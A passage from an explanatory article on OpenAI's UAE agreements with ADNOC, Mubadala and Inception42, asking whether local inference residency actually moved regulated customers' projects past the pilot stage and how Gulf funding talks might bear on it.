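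OpenAI's published terms may not apply to a system on G42's computers, so ADNOC's own contract would have to specify where login, text extraction and storage take place, and who can read the data. Plans for an oil field are commercially sensitive, so ADNOC has good reason to negotiate these points itself.

The agreement is also the clearest public sign that OpenAI's models will run on computers from G42. It doesn't show that the bank or the insurer would use the same machines, and the reports don't say whether ADNOC's system will run at Stargate UAE.

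### Mubadala and the five-year agreement

Mubadala will use OpenAI's models to find investment opportunities, analyse them and assess their risks. OpenAI already listed Mubadala as a user in November 2025, so the agreement extends an existing relationship. Stanciuc doesn't report where the models will run. An investor might want local processing for confidential information about companies it may buy, but could use a model abroad for published accounts and market reports.

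Under a five-year agreement, OpenAI and Inception42 will build AI products for large UAE organisations and bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools. For example, a bank might buy a finished complaints system from Inception42 instead of building one with OpenAI's API. The bank would have to ask Inception42 where each part runs, because the product could combine OpenAI's service with other software.

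For schools, the location is just as unclear, because Inception42 could give pupils a product other than ChatGPT Edu.

### Projects stuck at the pilot stage

In July 2026, Fast Company Middle East wrote that OpenAI's local service had allowed projects in banking, energy, healthcare and government to move past the pilot stage, where they had been stuck. The article was based on an interview with El Hamzawi, but this claim was in the journalist's own words. El Hamzawi said only that OpenAI could now work with many more regulated organisations.

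The article doesn't name any bank, hospital or agency that moved a project forward. In August, tbreak and Middle East AI News named no new customers, and the reports on the November agreements don't mention any banks or hospitals.

The food safety authority is a public body that uses inference residency, which supports El Hamzawi's claim. Its project is still a pilot, so it doesn't support the magazine's claim. ADNOC has made a longer commitment but has not announced a starting date.

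Some of the growth that El Hamzawi described can't have come from local GPUs. He said that organisations in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Morocco were using ChatGPT Enterprise and the coding agent Codex at scale. OpenAI offers neither storage nor inference residency in Saudi Arabia or Morocco. In June, a few weeks before the article appeared, it still excluded Codex from residency in every region.

El Hamzawi gave other reasons for adoption. He said that many employees already use ChatGPT at home, so they need less persuading than they would with most business software, and that the biggest changes happen when chief executives and boards get involved. A bank could therefore have expanded a pilot in 2026 because its board approved the money or the models had improved, and local processing might only have removed one objection.

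It is hard to tell how much inference residency mattered even to the Abu Dhabi government. In *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, Essaid (2026) reports that a senior official said the partnership with OpenAI began early in 2026, so the two sides may have started work before OpenAI offered inference residency in the UAE. Perhaps the government made local GPUs a condition, or OpenAI introduced them partly to win this customer. The government also had an alternative, since Microsoft was already running some OpenAI models in the UAE.

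The most convincing evidence would be a bank or hospital's account of a specific project that was held back by processing abroad and went into everyday use after moving to UAE GPUs. Such an account may still appear, since El Hamzawi told Fast Company Middle East that he expected OpenAI's current projects in the region to become examples for other companies.

### Talks with Gulf investors

OpenAI was also looking for money in the Gulf when Altman signed the agreements. Al-Monitor reported that it was pursuing a "massive new funding round" with help from Middle Eastern investors. According to Lee, funds in the region were discussing whether to join a round that could total $20 billion to $30 billion. Neither report names the funds or says how much they might contribute. Mubadala's agreement concerns the use of AI to analyse investments, and the reports don't describe it as a commitment to invest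 in OpenAI.

The UAE had already agreed to invest in American Stargate data centres as part of the Stargate UAE deal, according to OpenAI.

The funding round is large compared with what OpenAI is likely to earn from ordinary API customers in the country. The Abu Dhabi bank would pay $2,090 a month to process its complaints with GPT-5.5 on UAE GPUs. A thousand such customers would bring in:

1,000 × $2,090 × 12 months ≈ $25 million a year

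Even the lower figure for the funding round is about 800 times as much. Investment isn't revenue, and OpenAI would also earn income from ChatGPT subscriptions and large contracts such as ADNOC's. But the comparison suggests OpenAI could have good reason to offer local GPUs in the UAE even if few banks and hospitals use them. It may value the service partly for maintaining its relationship with a government that is already a customer and whose funds could become investors.

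OpenAI has not said that the funding talks influenced where it offers inference residency. If they did, smaller customers could benefit while OpenAI and Abu Dhabi are on good terms, because OpenAI would be less likely to withdraw the service if it earned little. But those customers would have less influence than Abu Dhabi over the service's future, so a bank that plans to rely on it for several years should ask for a long notice period in its contract.
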